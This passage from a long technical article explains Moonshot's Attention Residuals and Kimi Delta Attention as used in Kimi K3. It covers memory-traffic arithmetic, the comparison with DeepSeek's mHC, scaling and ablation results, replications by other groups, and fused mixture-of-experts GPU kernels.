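Other teams also have to adapt their software. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a technical post by LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang software for running models, describes one change. The training framework Megatron passes a single table of numbers between stages, so the engineers packed the running sum and the stored vectors into one table and unpacked them on arrival.

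### Running the finished model

A processor generating text often spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic. A simple implementation of Block AttnRes would reread all the completed blocks from memory for every layer. Moonshot's *two-phase calculation* avoids most of those reads.

This method relies on the fixed queries. When the model reaches a new block, it already has the queries for all 16 layers in that block, and the earlier blocks will not change. In the first phase, the model reads each completed block once and scores it against all 16 queries together. For each layer, it stores a weighted total of the blocks and the sum of the exponentials, but doesn't yet divide the total by the sum.

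The partial sum changes after every layer, so the second phase has to go through the layers in order. At each layer, the model scores the current partial sum, adds it to the stored totals and divides.

The three-vector example works the same way. Treat the embedding and the output of layer 1 as completed blocks with scores of 0, and the output of layer 2 as the partial sum with a score of ln 2. The first phase stores the vector (12, 12, 0) and the number 2. The second phase adds twice (0, −12, 12) to the vector and 2 to the number, which gives (12, −12, 24) and 4. Dividing gives (3, −3, 6), the same answer as before. The method is a reordering of the calculation and not an approximation. (The real program also subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, to prevent numbers too large for the processor to represent.)

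*Attention Residuals* measures the saving by how much data the residual mechanism reads and writes per token at each layer, in units of $d$, the number of entries in one vector. An ordinary residual connection uses $3d$, because it reads the running sum and the new output and writes their total. Block AttnRes uses $5.5d$ in a model with 128 layers and 8 blocks. Reading the completed blocks accounts for only $0.5d$ of that, because 16 layers share each read.

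Full AttnRes can use the same schedule, processing the layers in groups of 16 while keeping every output separate. Each layer reads an average of $7d$ from earlier groups and $15d$ from its own, and writes $2d$, for a total of $24d$. Without the schedule, the total is about $128d$, counted the same way.

The traffic that rises from $3d$ to $5.5d$ is a small part of the total. With two-byte numbers and vectors of 7,168 entries, the extra $2.5d$ is about 36 kilobytes. A layer also has to read its matrices, and a single square matrix of that width takes up about 103 megabytes. When a server handles many tokens together, it reads the matrices once for all of them, so the extra traffic becomes a larger fraction of the total. Moonshot measured an increase of less than 2% in latency, the time a user waits for output, on what it describes as typical workloads.

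The LMSYS post provides some outside evidence, although Moonshot collaborated on the work. A special GPU kernel for the AttnRes step raised Kimi K3's speed on a single request from 71.0 to 72.0 tokens per second, or about 1.4%. This gain doesn't show how much time AttnRes still takes.

Long prompts create a separate problem. When the model generates text one token at a time, it can discard a token's block sums as soon as that token has passed through all the layers. But it processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, so it has to hold the block sums for all of them together. For a prompt of 128K (131,072) tokens and 8 blocks, *Attention Residuals* gives the requirement as 15 GB. The figure matches vectors of 7,168 entries, the width that Kimbo Chen and colleagues give for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 models, at two bytes per entry:

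$$8 \times 131{,}072 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 15 \text{ GB}$$

Moonshot's engineers reduce this memory requirement by dividing the tokens among the processors that already share the work of each layer, so each processor stores the block sums for only its own tokens. With eight processors, each needs about 1.9 GB. The engineers also feed the prompt through the model in chunks of 16K tokens, an eighth of the full length, which reduces the requirement to below 0.3 GB per processor.

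### How mHC differs

The main rival design is DeepSeek's Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC). According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, DeepSeek uses it in its V4 model. AttnRes gives layers access to earlier outputs, while mHC widens the running sum.

An mHC model carries several running vectors, called *streams*, usually four. At each layer, one set of learned weights combines the streams into a single input, another distributes the layer's output among them, and a matrix mixes the streams with each other. The model can keep different information in different streams, so new outputs don't all accumulate in the same vector. But each layer reads only the current streams. If the model has mixed an early output into all four, a later layer has no separate copy of it to read.

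The mixing matrix caused problems in Hyper-Connections, the earlier design that mHC builds on. A signal passes through one such matrix per layer, so small effects multiply. A 10% gain per layer, for example, amplifies the signal about 3,000 times after 84 layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports peak amplification of about that size in a model with 27 billion parameters, along with a sudden rise in its loss during training.

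Their solution is to allow only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Such a matrix redistributes the streams without amplifying them overall, and multiplying two of them gives another of the same kind:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.58 & 0.42 \\ 0.42 & 0.58 \end{pmatrix}$$

The software approximates this condition by rescaling rows and columns alternately, 20 times. Peak amplification fell to about 1.6.

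Su argues that Hyper-Connections are themselves a form of attention between layers. After all the mixing steps, an early layer's output reaches a later layer with a weight that depends on both layers, much like a weight computed from a query and a key. But the streams have to carry the information through every layer in between, while AttnRes fetches it directly.

Four streams also require moving more data. The table compares the data moved per token per layer, as *Attention Residuals* counts it, for a model with four mHC streams and 128 layers in 8 blocks of 16.

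| Method | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residuals | $3d$ | $3d$ |
| Block AttnRes | $(N/S + 5)d$ | $5.5d$ |
| Full AttnRes | $(S + N)d$ | $24d$ |
| mHC with $m$ streams | $(8m + 2)d + 2m^2 + 4m$ | about $34d$ |

The $34d$ figure overstates how much data mHC moves in practice. Xie and colleagues' count assumes that every operation reads from and writes to memory separately. They also describe a kernel that combines several of those operations, cutting their reads from $13d$ to $5d$ and their writes from $12d$ to $4d$. With that change alone, the total falls to about $18d$. Block AttnRes still moves less data, but by a factor closer to three than six.

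The gap in training time is even smaller. Xie and colleagues report that mHC with four streams adds 6.7%, while Moonshot reports that Block AttnRes adds less than 4%. Each company timed its own method on its own models and systems, so the difference could partly reflect the quality of their engineering.

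## What the tests of Attention Residuals show

Moonshot's researchers tested AttnRes by training models that differed only in the residual rule and comparing their losses. AttnRes beat ordinary residual connections at every size they tried, and most groups that later trained models with it also saw an improvement. One group got the opposite result in several of its runs.

### The scaling experiment

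The main experiment used mixture-of-experts models of five sizes, from 194 million to 528 million active parameters (the parameters that a single token uses). At each size, the researchers trained a baseline with ordinary residuals, a model with Block AttnRes in about eight blocks, and a model with full AttnRes. *Attention Residuals* gives their losses on validation text, along with those of mHC-lite, a variant of DeepSeek's rival design:

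| Active parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary residuals | Block AttnRes | Full AttnRes | mHC-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 38.7 billion | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
| 241 million | 45.4 billion | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296 million | 62.1 billion | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436 million | 87.9 billion | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
| 528 million | 119.0 billion | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

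Block AttnRes lowered the loss by 0.020 to 0.026. Models of the same size used the same learning rate and other settings, which the researchers had chosen to suit the baseline. AttnRes might have done slightly better with settings of its own, so the comparison is conservative.

The evidence that AttnRes beats mHC is much weaker. Block AttnRes did worse than mHC at the three smaller sizes and better by 0.001 at the two larger ones, which is effectively a tie. Full AttnRes also did worse than mHC at 241 million parameters, although the paper states that it outperforms mHC. The main argument for Block AttnRes over mHC is therefore that it moves less data.

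### Where the 1.25-fold figure comes from

A drop of 0.02 in loss means little by itself, so the researchers converted it into a compute advantage, the factor by which the baseline's training compute would have to grow to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve to each set of results:

$$L_{\text{baseline}} = 1.891 \times C^{-0.057} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{block}} = 1.870 \times C^{-0.058}$$

Here $C$ is training compute in PFLOP/s-days. One PFLOP/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a whole day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. At 5.6 PFLOP/s-days, near the top of the tested range, the curves give losses of 1.714 and 1.692, a gap of 1.3%. If the baseline needs $k$ times as much compute to close that gap, then:

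$$1.714 \times k^{-0.057} = 1.692 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \left(\frac{1.714}{1.692}\right)^{1/0.057} \approx 1.013^{17.5} \approx 1.25$$

The power of 17.5 magnifies small errors. A gap of 1.0% would give 1.19, and a gap of 1.5% would give 1.30. Using the measured losses from the table instead of the fitted ones gives between 1.20 and 1.31, depending on model size.

The estimated compute advantage also depends on the exponent used to calculate it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) shows this for a modified version of the method. At 350 million parameters, that version's lead over the baseline is worth about 1.4 times the compute with an exponent of 0.15, 1.8 times with 0.089 and 2.6 times with 0.053. Moonshot's estimate is less uncertain because its researchers fitted the exponent to five of their own baseline models. But differences between the compute advantages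 in different papers partly reflect how each paper fitted its curve.

The curves are a poor guide to much larger models. Extrapolated, they imply that the advantage grows to about 1.49 at 100,000 PFLOP/s-days, but nearly all of that growth comes from the difference between exponents of 0.057 and 0.058. They also imply that Block AttnRes overtakes full AttnRes, whose curve is $1.865 \times C^{-0.057}$, at about 15 PFLOP/s-days. A coarse approximation is unlikely to beat the original just beyond the tested range, so this crossover probably comes from rounding and noise in the exponents.

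The figure measures operations, but a company pays for machine time. Moonshot reports that Block AttnRes adds at most 4% to training time. At that limit, the saving in time is closer to 1.20-fold. Both numbers are far below the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for Kimi K3, which combines many changes.

### The 48-billion-parameter run

The researchers also compared two much larger models, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active. The AttnRes model had 54 layers grouped into nine blocks. They trained both models on about 1.4 trillion tokens, with 1 trillion in the main phase and the rest drawn from higher-quality data.

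AttnRes scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. It rose from 59.1 to 62.2 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, both models scored 52.2, so the abstract's claim that AttnRes improved every task is slightly wrong.

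The most quoted gain, 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, is among the less certain ones, because the test has only 198 questions and the gain is 15 more correct answers. Two equally good models that answered independently would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. The HumanEval gain is five problems out of 164. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its 1.1-point gain is better evidence of a real difference than the larger gain on GPQA-Diamond.

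Moonshot's researchers suggest that tasks with several steps of reasoning benefit most, because later layers can retrieve and build on earlier results. The scores fit that idea loosely. They rose by 3.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 0.7 on GSM8K, which has simpler multi-step problems.

Measurements inside the two models support the explanation of why AttnRes helps. In the baseline, layer outputs grew steadily with depth, as the theory of dilution predicts. With Block AttnRes, they grew within each block and fell back at the boundary. Block AttnRes also spread the training signal more evenly across layers, while in the baseline it was disproportionately strong in the earliest ones.

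### Which parts of the method matter

To find out where the gain comes from, the researchers changed one part at a time in the model with 436 million active parameters, which has 32 layers:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residuals | 1.766 |
| Full AttnRes | 1.737 |
| Full, with a query calculated from the current token | 1.731 |
| Full, with sigmoid in place of softmax | 1.741 |
| Full, without normalised keys | 1.743 |
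| Full, with learned weights that ignore the text | 1.749 |
| Only the embedding and the last eight outputs | 1.764 |
| Block, 2 or 4 layers per block | 1.746 |
| Block, 8 layers per block | 1.748 |
| Block, 16 layers per block | 1.753 |
| Block, all 32 layers in one block | 1.757 |

Access to distant layers seems essential. A version limited to the embedding and the last eight outputs kept almost none of the benefit. It did slightly better than ordinary residuals, unlike the one Jianlin Su recalled, but the extra work would be hard to justify for a gain of 0.002.

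Weights that depend on the text matter less than Attention Residuals suggests. The paper cites DenseFormer, an earlier design with learned but fixed weights, which had a loss of 1.767, no improvement over the baseline. But AttnRes with fixed weights had a loss of 1.749, which is 0.017 of the full method's 0.029 improvement. More than half of the improvement therefore came from learning a good fixed mixture for each layer. The paper doesn't explain why DenseFormer didn't get the same benefit.

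In the version with a single block, each layer can draw only on the embedding and the sum of everything since, yet this version kept nearly a third of the gain. A good part of the benefit of AttnRes may therefore come from giving later layers direct access to the original token. The trained weights are consistent with this. Each layer gave most weight to the output just before it, but the embedding kept a noticeable share at all depths, especially in attention layers.

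Sigmoid gives every output its own weight between 0 and 1, so the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. Using it instead of softmax made the result only 0.004 worse. The choice of softmax probably matters much less than access to earlier layers.

### One run per setting

Moonshot's paper gives one result for each setting. Two training runs of the same design end at slightly different losses if they start from different random values, so a small gap between designs may be luck.

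*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Jonathan Su, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Su, an independent researcher and not the Jianlin Su who started the Moonshot project, trained two designs three times each at 0.5 billion parameters. Losses for the same design had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002. If Moonshot's models varied by a similar amount, chance can't plausibly explain the gaps of 0.020 or more between AttnRes and the baseline. It could easily explain the 0.001 gap between Block AttnRes and mHC, or the 0.002 difference from the sliding window. The gaps of 0.004 to 0.006 in the table are probably real, but three runs of each design on different data are weak evidence for that.

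Another of Moonshot's experiments partly makes up for the lack of repeats. The researchers trained 25 pairs of small models with the same compute but shapes ranging from deep and narrow to shallow and wide. AttnRes won all 25 comparisons, by 0.019 to 0.063. Its best model was also deeper and narrower than the baseline's best, as one would expect from a method that helps layers use earlier work. Deeper models are slower to run, however, so a company might not want to use one.

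The 48-billion-parameter comparison remains a single pair. Its benchmark gains all come from the same two models, so they are not 14 independent confirmations.

### Results from other groups

Between May and November 2026, other researchers published several modified versions of AttnRes, usually training the original for comparison. They had an interest in showing that their own versions beat the original, but little reason to favour the original over ordinary residuals, so their comparisons of those two are fairly good independent evidence.

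In Jonathan Su's version, each layer still averages whole vectors but uses only the last $r$ entries of each one as the key for calculating its score. He tried seven shortened key lengths with four ways of grouping the layers, and 27 of the 28 combinations beat the matching standard version. The best used 128 of 1,024 entries and lowered the loss by about 0.029 on average over three runs, slightly more than standard AttnRes had lowered it compared with ordinary residuals.

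Short keys can work because there are so few queries. A model with 48 learned queries uses at most 48 independent directions, however long its vectors are. Jonathan Su used this fact to convert six trained models to shorter keys without retraining, and their losses rose by less than 0.0001. But the limit on directions doesn't explain why models trained with short keys do better. Shorter keys save little computation, since standard AttnRes with eight blocks adds less than 0.2% to the arithmetic.

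The version in *Dual Attention Residuals*, from the Chinese institute TeleAI, keeps two running vectors, or streams, in each block and stores both at the end of the block. Each stream's stored vectors serve as keys for choosing among the other's, so no vector has to be its own key. In a test at 0.5 billion parameters, the loss was 2.708 for full AttnRes, 2.678 for two streams that each used their own keys, and 2.653 when each used the other's keys. Adding the second stream therefore accounted for a little over half of the gain.

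TeleAI's researchers also measured a higher overhead than Moonshot did. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, AttnRes cut training speed by about 9% and used 7.7 GiB more memory per processor. Their GPU kernels were not fully optimised, but other teams' kernels may well not be either at first. At that speed, a 1.25-fold compute advantage would shrink to about 1.14-fold in machine time.

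*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written partly at the social media company Xiaohongshu, reports the largest outside comparison. Its version makes four copies of each stored vector. One stays unchanged, and the others blend in the vectors of up to 4, 8 or 12 consecutive tokens, ending with the current one. Each copy has its own query, and the model combines the four results. On 12 benchmarks, a 28-billion-parameter model averaged 44.6 with ordinary residuals, 49.4 with AttnRes and 52.4 with the new version.

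They also estimated the compute advantage themselves, using models with about 2 to 17 billion parameters, and got 1.35 for AttnRes, 1.30 for mHC and 1.58 for their version. They fitted a different kind of curve, which levels off at a loss of 0.72 instead of falling towards zero, so the agreement with Moonshot's 1.25 is only rough. Still, a separate team with different models and data found an advantage of similar size. In one result that went against Moonshot's, AttnRes lowered the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, at both 18 and 28 billion parameters.

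A more distant relative, the design in *Depth Memory*, keeps the ordinary running sum and adds a matrix of fixed size from which each layer can read. It reached lower perplexity than both AttnRes and mHC at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better.)

### The runs in which AttnRes did worse

*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports the clearest failure. Luo, Cai and Hu wrote their own version of AttnRes from Moonshot's description. It helped at 220 and 533 million parameters, but raised perplexity from 29.70 to 31.76 at 1.0 billion and from 17.43 to 18.58 at 7.6 billion. Their alternative, which keeps the running sum and adds a weighted average of earlier contributions to it, beat ordinary residuals at every size.

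The table puts these results beside the others. Losses are comparable only within a row, because the groups used different data and models.

| Source and model | Ordinary residuals | AttnRes | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Su, 0.5 billion | 2.997 | 2.974 | 2.944 |
| *Dual Attention Residuals*, 1 billion | 2.716 | 2.704 | 2.684 |
| *Dual Attention Residuals*, 7 billion, MoE | 2.814 | 2.785 | 2.739 |
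| Qin and colleagues, 18 billion, MoE | 1.799 | 1.769 | 1.750 |
| Luo and colleagues, Delta, 1.0 billion | 3.391 | 3.458 | 3.374 |
| Luo and colleagues, Delta, 7.6 billion | 2.858 | 2.922 | 2.773 |
| Luo and colleagues, Multi-Head, 1 billion, science and code | 2.894 | 2.759 | 2.754 |
| Luo and colleagues, Multi-Head, 1 billion, web text | 3.175 | 3.279 | 3.111 |

Luo and colleagues blame the sources that AttnRes averages. They describe these sources as cumulative sums, each nearly identical to the one before, so deep layers can't distinguish them and weight them almost equally. But this doesn't match Moonshot's equations, in which each layer output or block sum is a separate source. If Luo and colleagues' code followed their description, they tested a different method from Moonshot's.

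Evenly spread weights may not be a problem. Jonathan Su's shorter keys made layers spread their weight over more sources, and the loss went down.

The very short training is a more likely cause. The 1.0-billion-parameter model was trained on about 0.33 billion tokens, or a third of a token per parameter, and the 7.6-billion-parameter model on even fewer per parameter. Moonshot's test models were trained on about 200 tokens per active parameter. A method that needs time to learn useful weights could perform poorly so early in training and well later.

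The same three researchers' *Multi-Head* paper makes the failure harder to dismiss. In it, they used separate layer outputs, but AttnRes still did worse than the baseline on general web text at 1 billion parameters, by an average of 0.093 over three runs. Those runs started with random queries, although Moonshot advises starting with zeros. In one comparison, starting with zeros reduced the gap from 0.082 to 0.018. Training for three times as long also left a gap.

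TeleAI's 1-billion-parameter model is the most useful comparison because it trained on text from the same web collection, FineWeb-Edu. It trained on 50 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as the longest of those runs, and AttnRes lowered its loss by 0.012. It also had 40 layers instead of 72, so the difference in results could come from depth as well as training length. On balance, the evidence suggests that AttnRes helps models with a normal amount of training, but it seems easier to get wrong than a plain sum.

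AttnRes is also awkward to add to a finished model. When Luo and colleagues put it into an existing model with 0.6 billion parameters, the loss jumped from 2.8 to 3.96 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. Their own version avoids the jump because it leaves the running sum in place.

### Whether several heads help

Ordinary attention between tokens usually has several *heads*, which calculate separate sets of weights, but AttnRes has only one. With eight heads and vectors of 1,024 entries, a layer would divide each vector into eight slices of 128 and could take one slice mostly from layer 3 and another mostly from layer 20. The extra heads would need no extra parameters, because the single query would be divided among them.

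Moonshot's researchers tried 16 heads with Block AttnRes, and the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752. They concluded that when a layer's output is relevant, it is relevant as a whole. Luo and colleagues argue instead that different parts of a vector need different layers, and that one set of weights forces a compromise between them.

The two groups' measurements conflict less than their arguments do. On their main collection of text, which is rich in science and code, Luo and colleagues also found that 16 heads did worse than one at all three sizes they tested. Their best results came from four or eight heads, which Moonshot's paper doesn't test, so both groups could be right about the numbers of heads they tried.

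The gain from eight heads is less well established. On that main collection, the multi-head version beat the single-head one by 0.001, 0.028 and 0.006 at 100 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters, with one run each. The first and last differences are too small to be much evidence of a gain. The advantage on web text was far larger, up to 0.168, but the single-head version did worse there than ordinary residuals, so the extra heads may mainly have protected against unstable training.

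Qin and colleagues agree with Moonshot that vectors shouldn't be cut into slices, so they gave each query whole vectors. In their tests at 10 billion parameters, four queries reading identical copies lowered the loss only from 1.867 to 1.862. Blending in neighbouring tokens lowered it to 1.847. They didn't try the same blending with ordinary residuals, so some of that gain may not come from choosing between layers.

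A run with four or eight heads on Moonshot's models and data would do much to settle the question. Until someone does one, a single head is a reasonable default for a long training run, and eight heads are easy to try if training is unstable.

### Adoption outside Moonshot

Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base is the main known case of another company using AttnRes in its own model. It has about 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, which is close to the number used by Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter test model.

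Yandex's engineers adapted the method to their own model. Yandex has no stake in Moonshot's paper, so it is unlikely to have done this for a method it thought useless. But its decision is only weak evidence of how large the gain is, and DeepSeek chose mHC instead.

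## Faster GPU code and Kimi Delta Attention

Attention Residuals lets a model reach a lower loss with the same amount of arithmetic. Chen's work on GPU kernels aimed instead to do the same arithmetic in less time or with less memory. He worked on kernels for mixture-of-experts layers at Tilde Research and later for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) at Moonshot.

### Why the same calculation can run at different speeds

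A GPU keeps most of its data in a large main memory and copies small pieces into much faster memory beside its calculating units. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second when multiplying matrices, but it can move only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from main memory. It therefore has to do about 295 operations for every byte it moves to keep its calculating units fully busy.

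*SonicMoE* (Guo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls a kernel *memory-bound* if it spends most of its running time moving data, and *compute-bound* if it spends most of it on arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices of width 4,096 is compute-bound, because the chip uses each number thousands of times and can do about 1,365 operations for each byte it moves. Adding 1 to every number in a list is memory-bound.

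Suppose a program has to double a billion two-byte numbers and then add 1 to each. With a separate kernel for each step, the chip reads and writes the whole list twice. Moving that 8 GB takes an H100 about 2.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes well under 0.1. Programmers can merge the two kernels into one, which they call *fusion*. The merged kernel doubles each number and adds 1 before writing it back, so it produces the same answers with half the traffic and in half the time.

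Mixture-of-experts layers benefit from fusion because designers have been making the experts smaller. Guo and colleagues estimate the operations per byte for one expert as:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{2}{d} + \frac{2}{n} + \frac{3}{T_e}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a token's vector, $n$ is the expert's internal width and $T_e$ is the number of tokens the expert receives. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $T_e = 1{,}024$, an expert of width 4,096 does 768 operations per byte. At a width of 256 it does only 267, which is too few to keep an H100 busy. The experts in Mixtral 8x22B, an early open-weight model of this type, were 2.7 times as wide as its token vectors, while those in Moonshot's Kimi K2 are less than a third as wide as that model's token vectors.

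In *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton*, Mitra (2026) removed 35% of the main-memory traffic by merging operations in a mixture-of-experts layer. Triton is a programming language that makes GPU kernels easier to write, and MoMoE uses it too.

### MoMoE

Tilde published MoMoE, short for "memory optimized mixture of experts", in July 2025. Chen is the fourth of five authors on the write-up. He arrived in Palo Alto that month, so unless he had started remotely, he had at most a few weeks to contribute to the first published version.

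A mixture-of-experts layer first collects the token vectors that each expert will process. Each expert multiplies its vectors by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The layer then puts the outputs back in the tokens' original order, multiplies them by the selector's scores and adds up the results for each token.

A simple program writes a copy of the collected vectors to main memory. With 32,768 tokens, eight experts per token and vectors of 4,096 two-byte entries, that copy is 2 GiB. Writing it and reading it back would take an H100 about 1.3 milliseconds per layer.

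Guo and colleagues say that MoMoE avoids the copy when the model runs forwards, because its matrix kernel fetches each vector from its original position. The kernel also applies the nonlinear function before writing out the product, and sends the expert's results straight to the right tokens. When training works backwards from the loss, MoMoE merges the derivative of the nonlinear function into a matrix kernel too, but uses a separate kernel to collect the vectors again.

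MoMoE can also save memory by recomputation, at the cost of repeating a matrix multiplication on the way back.

One of its other choices uses a lot of memory. Training has to work out how the loss would change with each of the selector's scores. Let $a$ be the expert's vector just before its second matrix $W_2$, and let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The derivative for a score $s$ is then:

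$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = g \cdot (a W_2) = (g W_2^\top) \cdot a$$

MoMoE uses the first form, which needs the expert's output $aW_2$. Keeping that output for every token and expert takes another 2 GiB per layer in the example above. SonicMoE, Guo and colleagues' program, uses the second form. It already calculates both parts of that form for other reasons.

This difference affected their measurements. On a model with 7 billion parameters and small experts, SonicMoE used 45% less memory per layer than ScatterMoE, an older program, and MoMoE used more than either. At 120 billion parameters, SonicMoE used over 3 GiB less per layer than MoMoE. In the backward pass of the smaller model, SonicMoE did 83% more operations per second than ScatterMoE and 115% more than MoMoE, so MoMoE ran at about 85% of ScatterMoE's speed.

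Guo and colleagues had an interest in beating both programs, and they wrote theirs later, using features of newer chips that Triton doesn't fully expose. They had less reason to favour ScatterMoE over MoMoE, though they thanked ScatterMoE's lead developer for help with their experiments. They also tested mainly small experts, which neither older program was designed for. A setting that recomputes more would reduce MoMoE's memory use but make it slower. MoMoE may well save memory in other conditions, but these results don't support calling it the most memory-efficient program of its kind.

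MoMoE was still a serious piece of engineering. Guo and colleagues credit it as an earlier example of two of the fusions in their own design, and one of those colleagues is Tri Dao, who is known for the widely used FlashAttention kernels. Their credit is better evidence of the quality of Chen's first research project than the memory figures are, although the author list doesn't show which kernels he wrote.

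### From ordinary attention to a fixed-size memory

KDA saves time and memory by changing the mathematics as well as the code. In ordinary attention, each head stores a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every token it has processed, and compares each new token's query $q_t$ with all the stored keys. This *key-value cache* grows with the text, and so does the time needed to read the cache.

*Linear attention* drops the exponential from the weights and uses the plain product of query and key, which lets the model rearrange the sum:

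$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i v_i^\top\right)^{\top} q_t$$

The expression $k v^\top$ is a table whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$th entry of $k$ times the $b$th entry of $v$. The sum of these tables doesn't depend on the query. The model can therefore keep one table $S$, add to it as each token arrives, and throw the separate keys and values away:

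$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

For a head with vectors of 128 entries, the table holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. An ordinary cache adds 256 numbers per token, 128 for the key and 128 for the value. It reaches the size of the table after 64 tokens, and after 1,048,576 tokens it holds about 268 million numbers, 16,384 times as many as the table.

The gap is smaller with multi-head latent attention (MLA), the full attention that Moonshot uses. MLA, designed by DeepSeek, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shared vector per token, which has 576 numbers in DeepSeek's own models. Fixed tables for 32 heads hold 524,288 numbers, so they save memory only after about 910 tokens. At a million tokens, the compressed cache is still over a thousand times larger than the tables.

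### Correcting and forgetting

Plain linear attention only adds to its memory. If each key has two entries and each value is a single number, storing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) changes an empty memory from (0, 0) to (3, 0). If the text later changes the value to 7, the memory becomes (10, 0), and looking up the key returns 10 instead of 7.

The *delta rule*, which DeltaNet uses, looks up the current answer first and stores only the error:

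$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

In the example, the memory returns 3, the error is 4, and the table becomes (7, 0). The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. The model calculates $\beta_t$ from the current token, so it can learn which tokens need a full correction. Each update is one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, on half the squared error of the lookup, so the memory in effect keeps training while the model processes text.

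The delta rule removes an old value only when a token with a similar key arrives, so outdated entries can stay indefinitely. Gated DeltaNet fixes this by multiplying the whole table by a number between 0 and 1 before each update. A factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of an entry after 100 tokens, while 0.999 leaves 90%. But when a head has only one factor, all its entries fade at the same rate.

KDA gives each of the 128 rows of the table its own factor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, define the update and the output as:

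$$S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) \text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The vector $\alpha_t$ contains the 128 factors, and $\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ multiplies each row by its own factor. Doubleword's *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* breaks the formula into steps, which are easy to follow in the small example. If the table is (7, 4) and the factors are (1, 0.5), fading gives (7, 2). A new token has the key (0, 1), the value 10 and $\beta_t = 0.5$. The memory returns 2, so the error is 8, and half of it is added to the second row, which gives (7, 6). With a single factor of 0.5, the 7 would have fallen to 3.5 even though the new token's key doesn't involve the first row.

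*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the formula reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all 128 factors are equal. It also notes that KDA is still restricted to a single write strength, $\beta_t$, for the whole head, although it forgets at many rates.

### What the fixed memory loses

A table of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of separate facts. If an empty table stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0), and then 5 under (0.6, 0.8) with a full correction, looking up the second key correctly returns 5. But the first key now returns 4.92 instead of 3, because the two keys overlap. Only perpendicular keys avoid this, and at most 128 vectors with 128 entries can all be perpendicular to one another, so storing new facts in a longer text has to distort some of the old ones.

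Small distortions may do little harm when the model needs only the gist of a text, but they matter when it has to repeat an exact number or name from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. The *Kimi Linear* report calls this kind of retrieval the main bottleneck for models with only linear attention. Moonshot therefore put one full-attention layer after every three KDA layers. The full-attention layers keep an entry for every token, so the model can still look up a detail that KDA has distorted.

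Full attention by itself treats earlier tokens as an unordered collection, so models normally add information about position. Moonshot left that information out of the full-attention layers and relied on KDA, whose fading memory makes it sensitive to the order and distance of tokens. In Moonshot's tests, this gave better results on long texts and similar results on short ones.

The two kinds of memory also complicate the software that runs the model. vLLM is a popular program for serving models, and according to its developers' post *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it has to manage a growing cache and a set of fixed-size tables side by side. LMSYS adds that KDA overwrites its table in place. A server can cut an ordinary cache back to any earlier token and continue from there, for instance when two users' prompts begin with the same document. With KDA, it can resume only from points where it saved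 a copy of the tables.

Moonshot chose the 3:1 ratio by training models with the same amount of computation and different mixtures of layers. The table gives their perplexity:

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training text | Validation text |
|---|---|---|
| None (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Validation loss differs by only about 0.002 between one and three KDA layers per full-attention layer, which could easily be luck. Three is the better choice mainly because it needs half as many full-attention layers. With 15, the model did worse on validation text than a model with only full attention, so the full-attention layers seem necessary.

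KDA's loss is about 0.021 lower than full attention's, but this lead depends on design details. KDA multiplies its output by a learned gate, and changing the gate's function from sigmoid to swish, another common choice, raised validation perplexity from 5.65 to 5.81. That increase would have been enough to erase the lead, so another team's version of KDA might not beat full attention on the first attempt.

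### The Kimi Linear results

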